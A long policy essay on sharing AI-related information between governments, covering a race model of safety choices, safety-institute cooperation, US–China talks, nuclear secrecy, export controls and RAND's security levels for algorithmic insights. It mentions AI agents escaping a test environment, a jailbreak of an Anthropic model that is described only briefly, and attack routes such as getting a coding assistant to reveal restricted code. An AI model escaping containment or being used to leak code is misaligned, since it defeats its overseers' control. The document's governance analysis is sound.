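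Some information is easy to divide. For example, an institute can share the evidence that a danger exists and withhold the method for producing that danger. This doesn't work for human feedback, because the same training makes a model both safer and more capable. The institute could wait until the technique had lost its commercial value, but other countries' models would be trained without it in the meantime. It could also ask whether the recipient would soon discover the technique anyway, in which case sharing gives away little. If neither settles the matter, the decision depends on how both sides would behave once sharing had narrowed the gap between them.

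### A model of dangerous races

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a mathematical model of that behaviour in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (earlier titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). They mainly ask whether a race becomes more dangerous when the competitors know each other's capabilities.

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each begins with a capability *x*, which depends on things such as its wealth, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. More safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. A state that leads in performance by *d* wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐᵈ), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0 the winner is random, and when *m* is very large a state with even a tiny lead is almost certain to win.

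The winner then uses the technology. This goes well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *η* to the loser, where *η* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both states. At *η* = 1, a state regards its rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

The model covers three cases, which differ in what each state knows about capabilities. In the unknown case, neither state knows any capability, even its own, and both choose the same safety level. In the private case, each knows only its own capability, and a more capable state chooses more safety because it is probably ahead. In the public case, each state knows both capabilities and bases its choice on the gap between them. The states can be careful when the gap is large, but they cut safety to get ahead when it is small.

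In a fully decisive race, where the better performer always wins, making capabilities public can raise or lower safety. Suppose enmity is total and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If capabilities are private, the formulas give each state a safety level of half its capability. If they are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1.

| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if private | Risk of disaster if public |
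|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 25% | 100% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

In the unknown case, both states would choose full safety and there would be no risk. These percentages illustrate the logic and have no value as forecasts. In this example, publicity prevents a needless race between unequal states but provokes a reckless one between equal states, and the second effect is larger on average.

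When luck matters more, cutting safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning but is just as likely to cause a disaster. With total enmity, two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2 ÷ *m*, or full safety if *m* is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
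| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% |

Public knowledge is therefore the most dangerous case only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, private knowledge is more dangerous, because a state that fears it is behind keeps taking risks even when the gap between it and its rival is large. The unknown case is never more dangerous than the private one. Public knowledge looked more harmful in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman because that model assumed the better performer always wins.

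The "highly decisive" condition is less extreme than it sounds. In the numerical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, publicity becomes the greater danger once *m* passes 6. At that point, a side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time.

### How far the model applies to AI

The model makes strong assumptions. Only two states compete, and they choose their safety levels once and at the same time. Neither can raise its capability during the race. Each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and both states know how decisive the race is and how hostile they are. Information is either complete and true or absent. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, the risk rises, because each state bears only part of the consequences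 of its carelessness.

The assumption that information is true matters a great deal. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The model suggests the Americans might have given up the race if they had seen convincing proof of a large Soviet lead. They had only the boast and their own mistaken estimates, so they believed they were behind and built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

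Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. In a summary for non-specialists, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

The model also leaves out agreements to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes later work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to sustain a slower pace, presumably because neither can see whether the other is keeping to it. Making capabilities public might therefore help two rivals keep to a slower pace over repeated choices, even if it encourages recklessness in a single race.

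Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and developers understand how resources turn into results. They give the example of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important findings. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building one would take, and the United States was spending heavily and taking greater risks. AI developers now know that more computing power brings fairly predictable gains, which suggests a decisive race, although unexpected discoveries suggest a less decisive one.

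The model also applies to the safety technique that improves capability. Suppose that sharing the technique in the fully decisive public race would narrow the gap from 0.8 to 0.6. The leader would cut its safety level from 80% to 60%, and the risk of disaster would double from 20% to 40%. If the states' choices then stayed the same, the technique would have to halve that risk to bring it back to 20%. In a race that depended mostly on luck, narrowing the gap would reduce safety little or not at all, so sharing would be much easier to justify.

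### What the institutes have shared

The Network's joint work has mostly stayed in Thurnherr's first tier. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that its first joint test, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Because that model is open-weight, members could compare results without handling a company's secrets. The test covered general knowledge, several languages and whether the model added facts that were not in a text it was given.

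Two more exercises followed in 2025, one on whether models follow safety rules in different languages and the other on AI agents. Neither *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) nor the UK AI Security Institute's account of the agent exercise lists the United States as a participant. The US institute, which has the closest access to most of the leading developers, may therefore have contributed little to either exercise.

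In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became the network's coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The United States remained a member, and CAISI hosted the meeting. NIST (2026) reported that the consensus emerging there reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would use future discussions to advocate for American interests. Bucknall and colleagues warn about rivals using standards this way, and allies evidently do it too.

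The Network published guidance in July 2026 on automated evaluations, which put questions to a model and score the answers without a person judging each one. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says it is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Canada's contribution to a related series, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends reporting enough for readers to understand and trust the results. That advice can conflict with Thurnherr's scheme, because an institute often has reason to withhold the details that make a result credible, such as the prompts.

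Britain and the United States have had more sensitive exchanges. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how both countries' institutes examined the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2025. In October 2026, Washington dropped a policy that had kept new American models from the British institute, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

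Governments have also pooled evidence that was already public. More than 100 experts wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Bucknall and colleagues count such reviews among the shared protocols, and think the reviews suit rivals well as long as politics doesn't distort the science.

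A call that France announced on 9 November 2026 goes a little further. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, signed a text supporting independent evaluations, whose non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the announcement set no timetable or sanctions. If the companies decide which results are sensitive, the directory may contain only what they would have published anyway.

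### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have disclosed very little sharing of technical information. In November 2024, under President Biden, they agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their next significant agreement came in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promised a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

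Trump made clear that he would limit what the United States shared. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). He put the American lead at a year or more, while most estimates for released models that year ranged from two to ten months. In the race model, convincingly demonstrating a long lead might persuade China to compete less, but boasting without evidence could have the opposite effect, as Khrushchev's boasting did.

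On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange could fall into either of two categories used by Bucknall and colleagues. A list of dangers that developers should test for is a low-risk shared protocol. Advice on how to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities belongs with evaluations, and could help China's developers as well as its testers.

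Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Making this promise doesn't require either side to disclose secrets, but neither can easily tell whether the other is keeping it. Joint research on verification could eventually help, although checking who made a military decision looks much harder than counting chips.

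Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The incident channel is the arrangement most likely to carry sensitive information. Suppose the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July had attacked Chinese networks. An alert listing the affected addresses and the signs of an intrusion would have helped Chinese defenders. An explanation of how the agents escaped would also have revealed to China weaknesses in OpenAI's security. Even the alert alone would have revealed something about what the agents could do.

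Thurnherr treats definitions of an incident as safe to share and detailed reports of breaches at AI companies as requiring high trust. The two governments could therefore agree in advance on what counts as a serious incident, and on what an alert must contain, without disclosing any actual case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had not said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, neither government can tell whether the other's silence means nothing serious has happened.

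## Nuclear secrecy and export control as models for AI

Governments can decide what to share with each other only if they can control what companies and scientists share on their own. The United States has two legal models for this. The Atomic Energy Act makes knowledge about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it. Export law lets people share most technical knowledge freely within the country but can require a licence to share it with foreigners. Some people want AI research to be protected like nuclear secrets, and in 2026 the US government briefly used export law to restrict two AI models.

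### The physicists' campaign to withhold fission results

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw that the newly discovered splitting of uranium might make a bomb possible. He asked his colleagues to stop publishing results that German scientists could use. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish, and Niels Bohr at first insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. According to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Bohr then helped persuade leading American and British physicists to accept a voluntary ban. Frédéric Joliot in France refused, apparently because an American journal had printed a letter sent in before all the Americans had agreed to the ban. Publication continued for about another year, and the historian Spencer Weart found that the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only after that.

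The campaign's best-known success was keeping Fermi's measurements of graphite secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. In the autumn of 1940 Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite, which is cheap, would work. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but eventually gave in. A few months later Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and the German project turned to heavy water instead.

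Withholding the number probably delayed the Germans and did the Americans very little harm. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and claims that the Germans' mistake doomed their bomb. That is too strong, because heavy water also works as a moderator and Germany never put anything like American resources into a bomb.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that work on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, inferred that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Conjecture warns its staff that making an open project secret can give outsiders the same kind of clue.

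### Compartmentalisation and the spies it missed

General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, relied on compartmentalisation, under which most workers knew only their own task. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let the scientists there discuss one another's problems.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described how compartmentalisation could endanger workers. Staff at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them enough about how it behaved. Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain.

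Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces tapped telephones and read mail but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. The two most important spies there were Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theoretical physicist who had come from the British programme, and Ted Hall, an American who offered his services to the Soviet Union at 19. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies passed on about 10,000 pages from the project in total. Compartmentalisation limits what someone at the edge of a project can steal, but Fuchs and Hall worked near the centre.

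Sharing information with an ally created another route for leaks. The historian John Earl Haynes, in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, says that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the Manhattan Project mainly through its sources in the British programme, which exchanged information with the American one.

### What the Smyth Report revealed

Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the atomic bomb project. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb, and they expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted a clear line between what people could and could not discuss, since journalists and tens of thousands of former workers would otherwise reveal information piecemeal. The report left out some details on purpose, as the NSA did in its encryption guidance.

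Groves allowed the report to be published because he thought the secrets that mattered were the most technical ones. His critics thought the general outline of the American programme would save a rival more time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who judges the critics "more right than wrong". The report showed Soviet scientists how large an effort they would need and which paths might work. It also gave them a checklist of problems in separating isotopes (different forms of the same element) and served as a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers.

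Neither Groves nor his critics knew that spies had already given the Soviet Union many of the missing details. Because it had both the outline and the details, its success doesn't show how much either would have helped alone. The case of o1 is easier to interpret because OpenAI had disclosed only an outline. DeepSeek still caught up within months, which fits the critics' view.

How much followers gain from stolen details also depends on what they lack. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies will matter less if AI progress comes mainly from making known kinds of model larger, because followers will then need chips more than ideas. Spies could still steal engineering details, but would find it much harder to steal research taste, an experienced scientist's sense of which problems are worth trying.

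### How much time espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spies saved it about two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without them. A biography of the British spy Melita Norwood credits her with speeding up the programme by five years. That is hard to believe for one spy among several, and History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls the book controversial and notes that its author was her friend.

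The Soviet Union was slow to act on the information it had about the American bomb. Carnegie Corporation (1995), describing research by the historian David Holloway, reported that Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even as the Americans prepared their first test. A KGB officer attributed this to the doubts of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific director, could not tell his colleagues about the spies, so he suggested promising ideas at meetings and they did the research themselves. The scientists feared American disinformation and had reason to expect execution if their first test failed, so it helped that two spies had supplied the same plutonium design.

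Uranium was another obstacle for the Soviet Union, because the Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of good ore. The Soviets got theirs from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and later from mines in Central Asia, according to The New York Review of Books. This poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 for the simpler kind of bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen plutonium design therefore undermined the West's control of ore. A stolen training method that needs fewer chips would undermine chip controls in the same way.

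### Knowledge that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covers information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, unless the government has declassified it. Unlike other government information, Restricted Data is secret without an official deciding to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The government interprets the category to include even what a private citizen works out from public sources.

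The government relied on that reading in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from unclassified material and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows the government to block publication by people who never had access to its secrets.

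The 1946 Act also gave the government ownership of the nuclear material and the plants that produced it. In 1954 Congress loosened the law so that companies could build power stations. Even in the nuclear field, then, a commercial market required the government to share more.

### How export law treats technical knowledge

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover technology as well as goods. The University of Pittsburgh defines "technology" in these rules as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It includes blueprints, formulae, training and working knowledge.

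Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or when the company describes it to that person in speech or writing. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to people with protected status, such as refugees.

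Two exclusions keep most science outside these rules. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology that anybody can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results of research that scientists intend to publish. A result can become subject to the rules again if a company decides to keep it private.

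Export law therefore restricts a method only while its holder keeps it private. A developer may need a licence to explain the method to one foreign engineer but not to post it online for everyone.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco briefs an engineer from a German partner company. The engineer is a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Germany three years ago, so anything the developer releases to her counts as an export to Germany.

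| What the developer does | How the rules treat it | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a published scaling law | Excluded as published | None |
| Shows her the model answering questions | Probably not a release, because she sees no weights or code | Probably none |
| Describes an unpublished training method | Covered, but the control list has no general entry for such methods | Probably none for Germany |
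| Explains the secret design of its advanced AI chip | Covered, and on the control list | Depends on the rules for Germany |

A confidentiality agreement would not change these answers. If the developer held the briefing by video while she was in Munich, the release would be an ordinary export instead of a deemed one. If she had never gained residency outside China, sharing the chip design with her would count as an export to China, and BIS would probably refuse a licence.

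The training method may be the most valuable item in the briefing, yet it is among the least restricted. BIS could change this by adding such methods to its control list or by sending the developer a letter that imposes a licence requirement. Either step would do little to prevent theft, because licences govern deliberate transfers.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

A week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) set out controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about a month to perform that many.

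According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS expected to approve exports to 17 partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, and to refuse most others. An exception would have let companies based in the United States or a partner country move weights to many other places without a licence. Permanent regular employees of these companies could also have worked with the weights, whatever their nationality.

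The rule exempted open-weight models because the regulations do not cover published technology. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced open-weight model, so the control on a closed model would lapse once somebody published the weights of a model trained with more computing power. This exemption avoided spending effort on weights that gave a recipient little beyond what they could already download. The rule did not restrict training methods.

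The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS made these objections to the whole rule, which also limited chip exports, and gave no separate reason for dropping the controls on model weights.

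### The 18-day control on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

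The dispute was over a jailbreak. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that Amazon had found a way round Fable's guardrails, and that the government said this bypass gave the model the abilities of Mythos. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which were all previously known and which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

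BIS can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

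Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis weak. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted people from everywhere. Fable's users also never received its weights or code, and BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Copying a model through distillation is harder and less complete, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly.

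A better argument for the government is that individual answers can be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such answers. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block them. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export law, so its members evidently doubted that existing law was enough.

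The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Anthropic's Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the export controls on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releasing future models.

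The order did little to prevent leakage. The weights had stayed on computers under Anthropic's control, and anyone who had already collected answers for distillation could keep them. The order also locked out foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best able to fix the jailbreak. However, it gave the government a strong bargaining position, since Anthropic was losing access to its customers every day.

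Officials have kept using that kind of pressure. While the controls were in force, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, but objected to making such vetting the long-term default. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, later vowed to use tools including export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

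### The case for classifying AI research

Classification would restrict Americans as well as foreigners, since only people with a clearance and a need to know could see the protected work. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this degree of secrecy in *Situational Awareness*. He expected new algorithmic insights to help China as much as having ten to a hundred times the computing power, far outweighing what it was losing to export controls on chips. Meanwhile, thousands of people at American companies had access to important secrets with hardly any vetting.

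He doubted that any private company could resist a determined intelligence agency, and argued that only the government can vet people intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, and guard data centres like military bases. He wanted researchers to work in the sealed rooms that officials use for secret documents. He thought this could work because only a few dozen people at a company need to know exactly how to implement a given breakthrough.

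All this was partly for safety. A developer with a lead of one or two years could spend months making a dangerous system safe, which a lead of only a month or two would not allow. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that spying makes rivals more hostile to each other, which raises the risk of an accident in the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. On this view, people who care about safety should oppose espionage even if they do not mind which developer wins.

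Aschenbrenner acknowledged that strict security slows research. He argued that no company will accept a 10% slowdown alone, for fear of losing to domestic competitors, but that the country is better off with research at 90% of full speed than with all of it stolen.

Whether the country gains depends on how much security slows the follower. Suppose the leader and the follower now advance at the same pace, so the gap between them stays constant. If security slows the leader to 90% of that pace and the follower to 50%, the gap grows by about five months each year. If the follower slows only to 80%, the gap grows by about one month a year, and at 95% it shrinks.

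Aschenbrenner's argument requires a follower that depends heavily on leaks. DeepSeek doesn't fit that description well, because it had developed much of its reasoning method itself.

He also predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese models were only months behind American ones in 2026, but there is no public evidence that stolen methods were the reason. Distillation, published research and the Chinese companies' own discoveries could all explain the small gap.

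### How AI research differs from bomb research

The US government owned the Manhattan Project and was its only customer, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and earn their money by letting the public use them. The government could classify the training methods and leave the products on sale, but customers could still distil the models by training their own on the outputs. If it classified the models as well, companies would lose the revenue that pays for their research, and the government would have to replace it.

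Much of the knowledge is also already public. Aschenbrenner concedes that until a couple of years before he wrote, AI companies published nearly everything, including the basic design of language models and many ways to make them efficient. A new law could protect only later improvements, which often don't stay secret for long. If a follower takes six months to rediscover a method, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, that could happen before a new employee receives a security clearance.

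AI has no exact equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, but companies everywhere use them for ordinary business. A country that stole a bomb design still had to find ore and build reactors, whereas a thief with suitable hardware can use stolen model weights immediately. This makes the case for guarding weights stronger than for guarding most methods.

AI companies depend on foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warns that controlling access to weights by nationality would make recruiting them much harder. The Manhattan Project also depended on foreigners, including Fermi and Szilard. A nationality test would have excluded both men but not Hall, an American who spied partly because he did not want a country with a nuclear monopoly to blackmail the Soviet Union. An AI researcher who believed in open science or distrusted the government might leak for similar reasons.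 A law that forced all the leading work into one government programme could strengthen such motives.

Free speech law also limits how far the government can control AI knowledge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government can still restrict protected speech if it has a strong enough reason, and it can require secrecy from people who accept a clearance. It would have a much harder time silencing a university researcher who discovered a training method independently. The *Progressive* case did not settle whether the government can suppress independently developed ideas, even about hydrogen bombs.

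Classification would also exclude most of the people who now check AI companies' work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy can make AI harder to understand and therefore more dangerous, and that heavy security may drive scientists away from the most conscientious projects. Outside evaluators would need clearances to test a model, and a classified report of a safety failure might never reach other developers whose models have the same flaw. Officials may also value secrecy as a way to avoid oversight. The leaders of the Manhattan Project cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage.

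A narrower law could avoid some of these drawbacks. Congress could protect the weights of the most dangerous models and the details of a few recent methods, while exempting evidence of safety problems. Companies can already adopt graded protections for their insights, such as RAND's five security levels, but a law could add criminal penalties and government help with vetting staff. It could also make each secret's protection expire after a year unless an official gives reasons for renewing it.

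## RAND's five security levels for algorithmic insights

A developer can tighten its own security without waiting for a new law, but it has to decide how much is enough. In a RAND report published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels (ISLs), each a set of measures that should stop attackers of a particular strength. The developer itself decides which insight to protect and which attackers it is worried about, and the scheme describes the security it would probably need.

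The levels build on an earlier RAND scheme for model weights. A developer has to protect its weights too, because someone who steals a model may be able to work out some of the methods behind it. It can choose different levels for its weights and its methods. A company that thinks thieves mainly want its weights could aim for the fourth level for the weights and the second for its methods.

### How RAND set the levels

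RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight people for 45 minutes each. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of each strength and whether the proposed measures would stop those attacks. RAND converted the yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and compared the feasibility and prevention scores to get a "gap score". Suppose 16 of the 20 experts thought a criminal gang could carry out an attack, but only eight thought the measures meant for criminal gangs would prevent it. That gap would suggest the security level was too weak, while a gap in the other direction would suggest it demanded more than necessary.

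The panel included four security engineers, four security managers and three specialists in human intelligence (obtaining secrets through people), but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. It was therefore better placed to judge the threats than to judge how the measures would affect research. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full feasibility scores, but that appendix contains none, so outsiders cannot see how closely the experts agreed on any particular attack.

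Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the levels a rough calibration tool, not a standard that a company can pass or fail. They don't rank the measures within a level or estimate the damage from any theft.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

Four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect. The first is size, since an employee can memorise a short trick but not tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, because every engineer who needs the method for their work could reveal it. The third is the medium, since an insight may exist in code, in slides for managers or only in somebody's head, and a thief would need a different method for each. The fourth is whether outsiders can observe the insight. Anyone who used o1 could see that it reasoned at length, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

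Transferability and shelf life also affect how much a thief would want the insight. A transferable method works on many kinds of model and hardware, and one with a long shelf life stays useful for years.

Companies can guard weights by keeping them on a few servers and limiting how fast data can leave. If a model takes up a terabyte and the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, copying the model would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. A three-kilobyte page describing a training method would get out in three thousandths of a second. The cap also does nothing to stop an employee from describing the method in conversation.

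Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Attention is one of the most important ideas in the field, but it is small enough that one researcher could explain it to another in a phone call.

The same insight usually exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in a code repository, a design document and the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing the code protects only one copy. The scheme therefore designs each level to cover everything an attacker of a given strength might try, rather than matching particular measures to particular kinds of insight.

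### Five kinds of attacker and 44 ways in

RAND defines attackers by their "operational capacity", and each level should stop the attackers with the same number.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker working alone | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang, industrial spies or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
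| 4 | State-backed hackers or an intelligence agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state pursuing one of its top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

An insider has far less money and help than a criminal gang but already has access. RAND puts both at the same security level because defending against them costs about the same, although the measures differ.

These budgets are small compared with what a good insight may be worth. If Amodei is right that some secrets just a few lines of code long are worth $100 million, a $10 million operation breaks even with a one-in-ten chance of stealing one. The leading states can each mount more than 100 operations of that size a year.

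The report lists 44 routes by which these attackers could obtain an insight.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting a flaw the company has not patched |
| Misusing genuine credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Defeating the login system |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection |
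| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Listening to a meeting |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Breaking into a vendor that holds the information |

Most of these attack methods also threaten weights. The team added six because people can say, see or remember an insight. The six include surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, and former employees. Such methods need little skill. The report cites a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to pick up sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking around, and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

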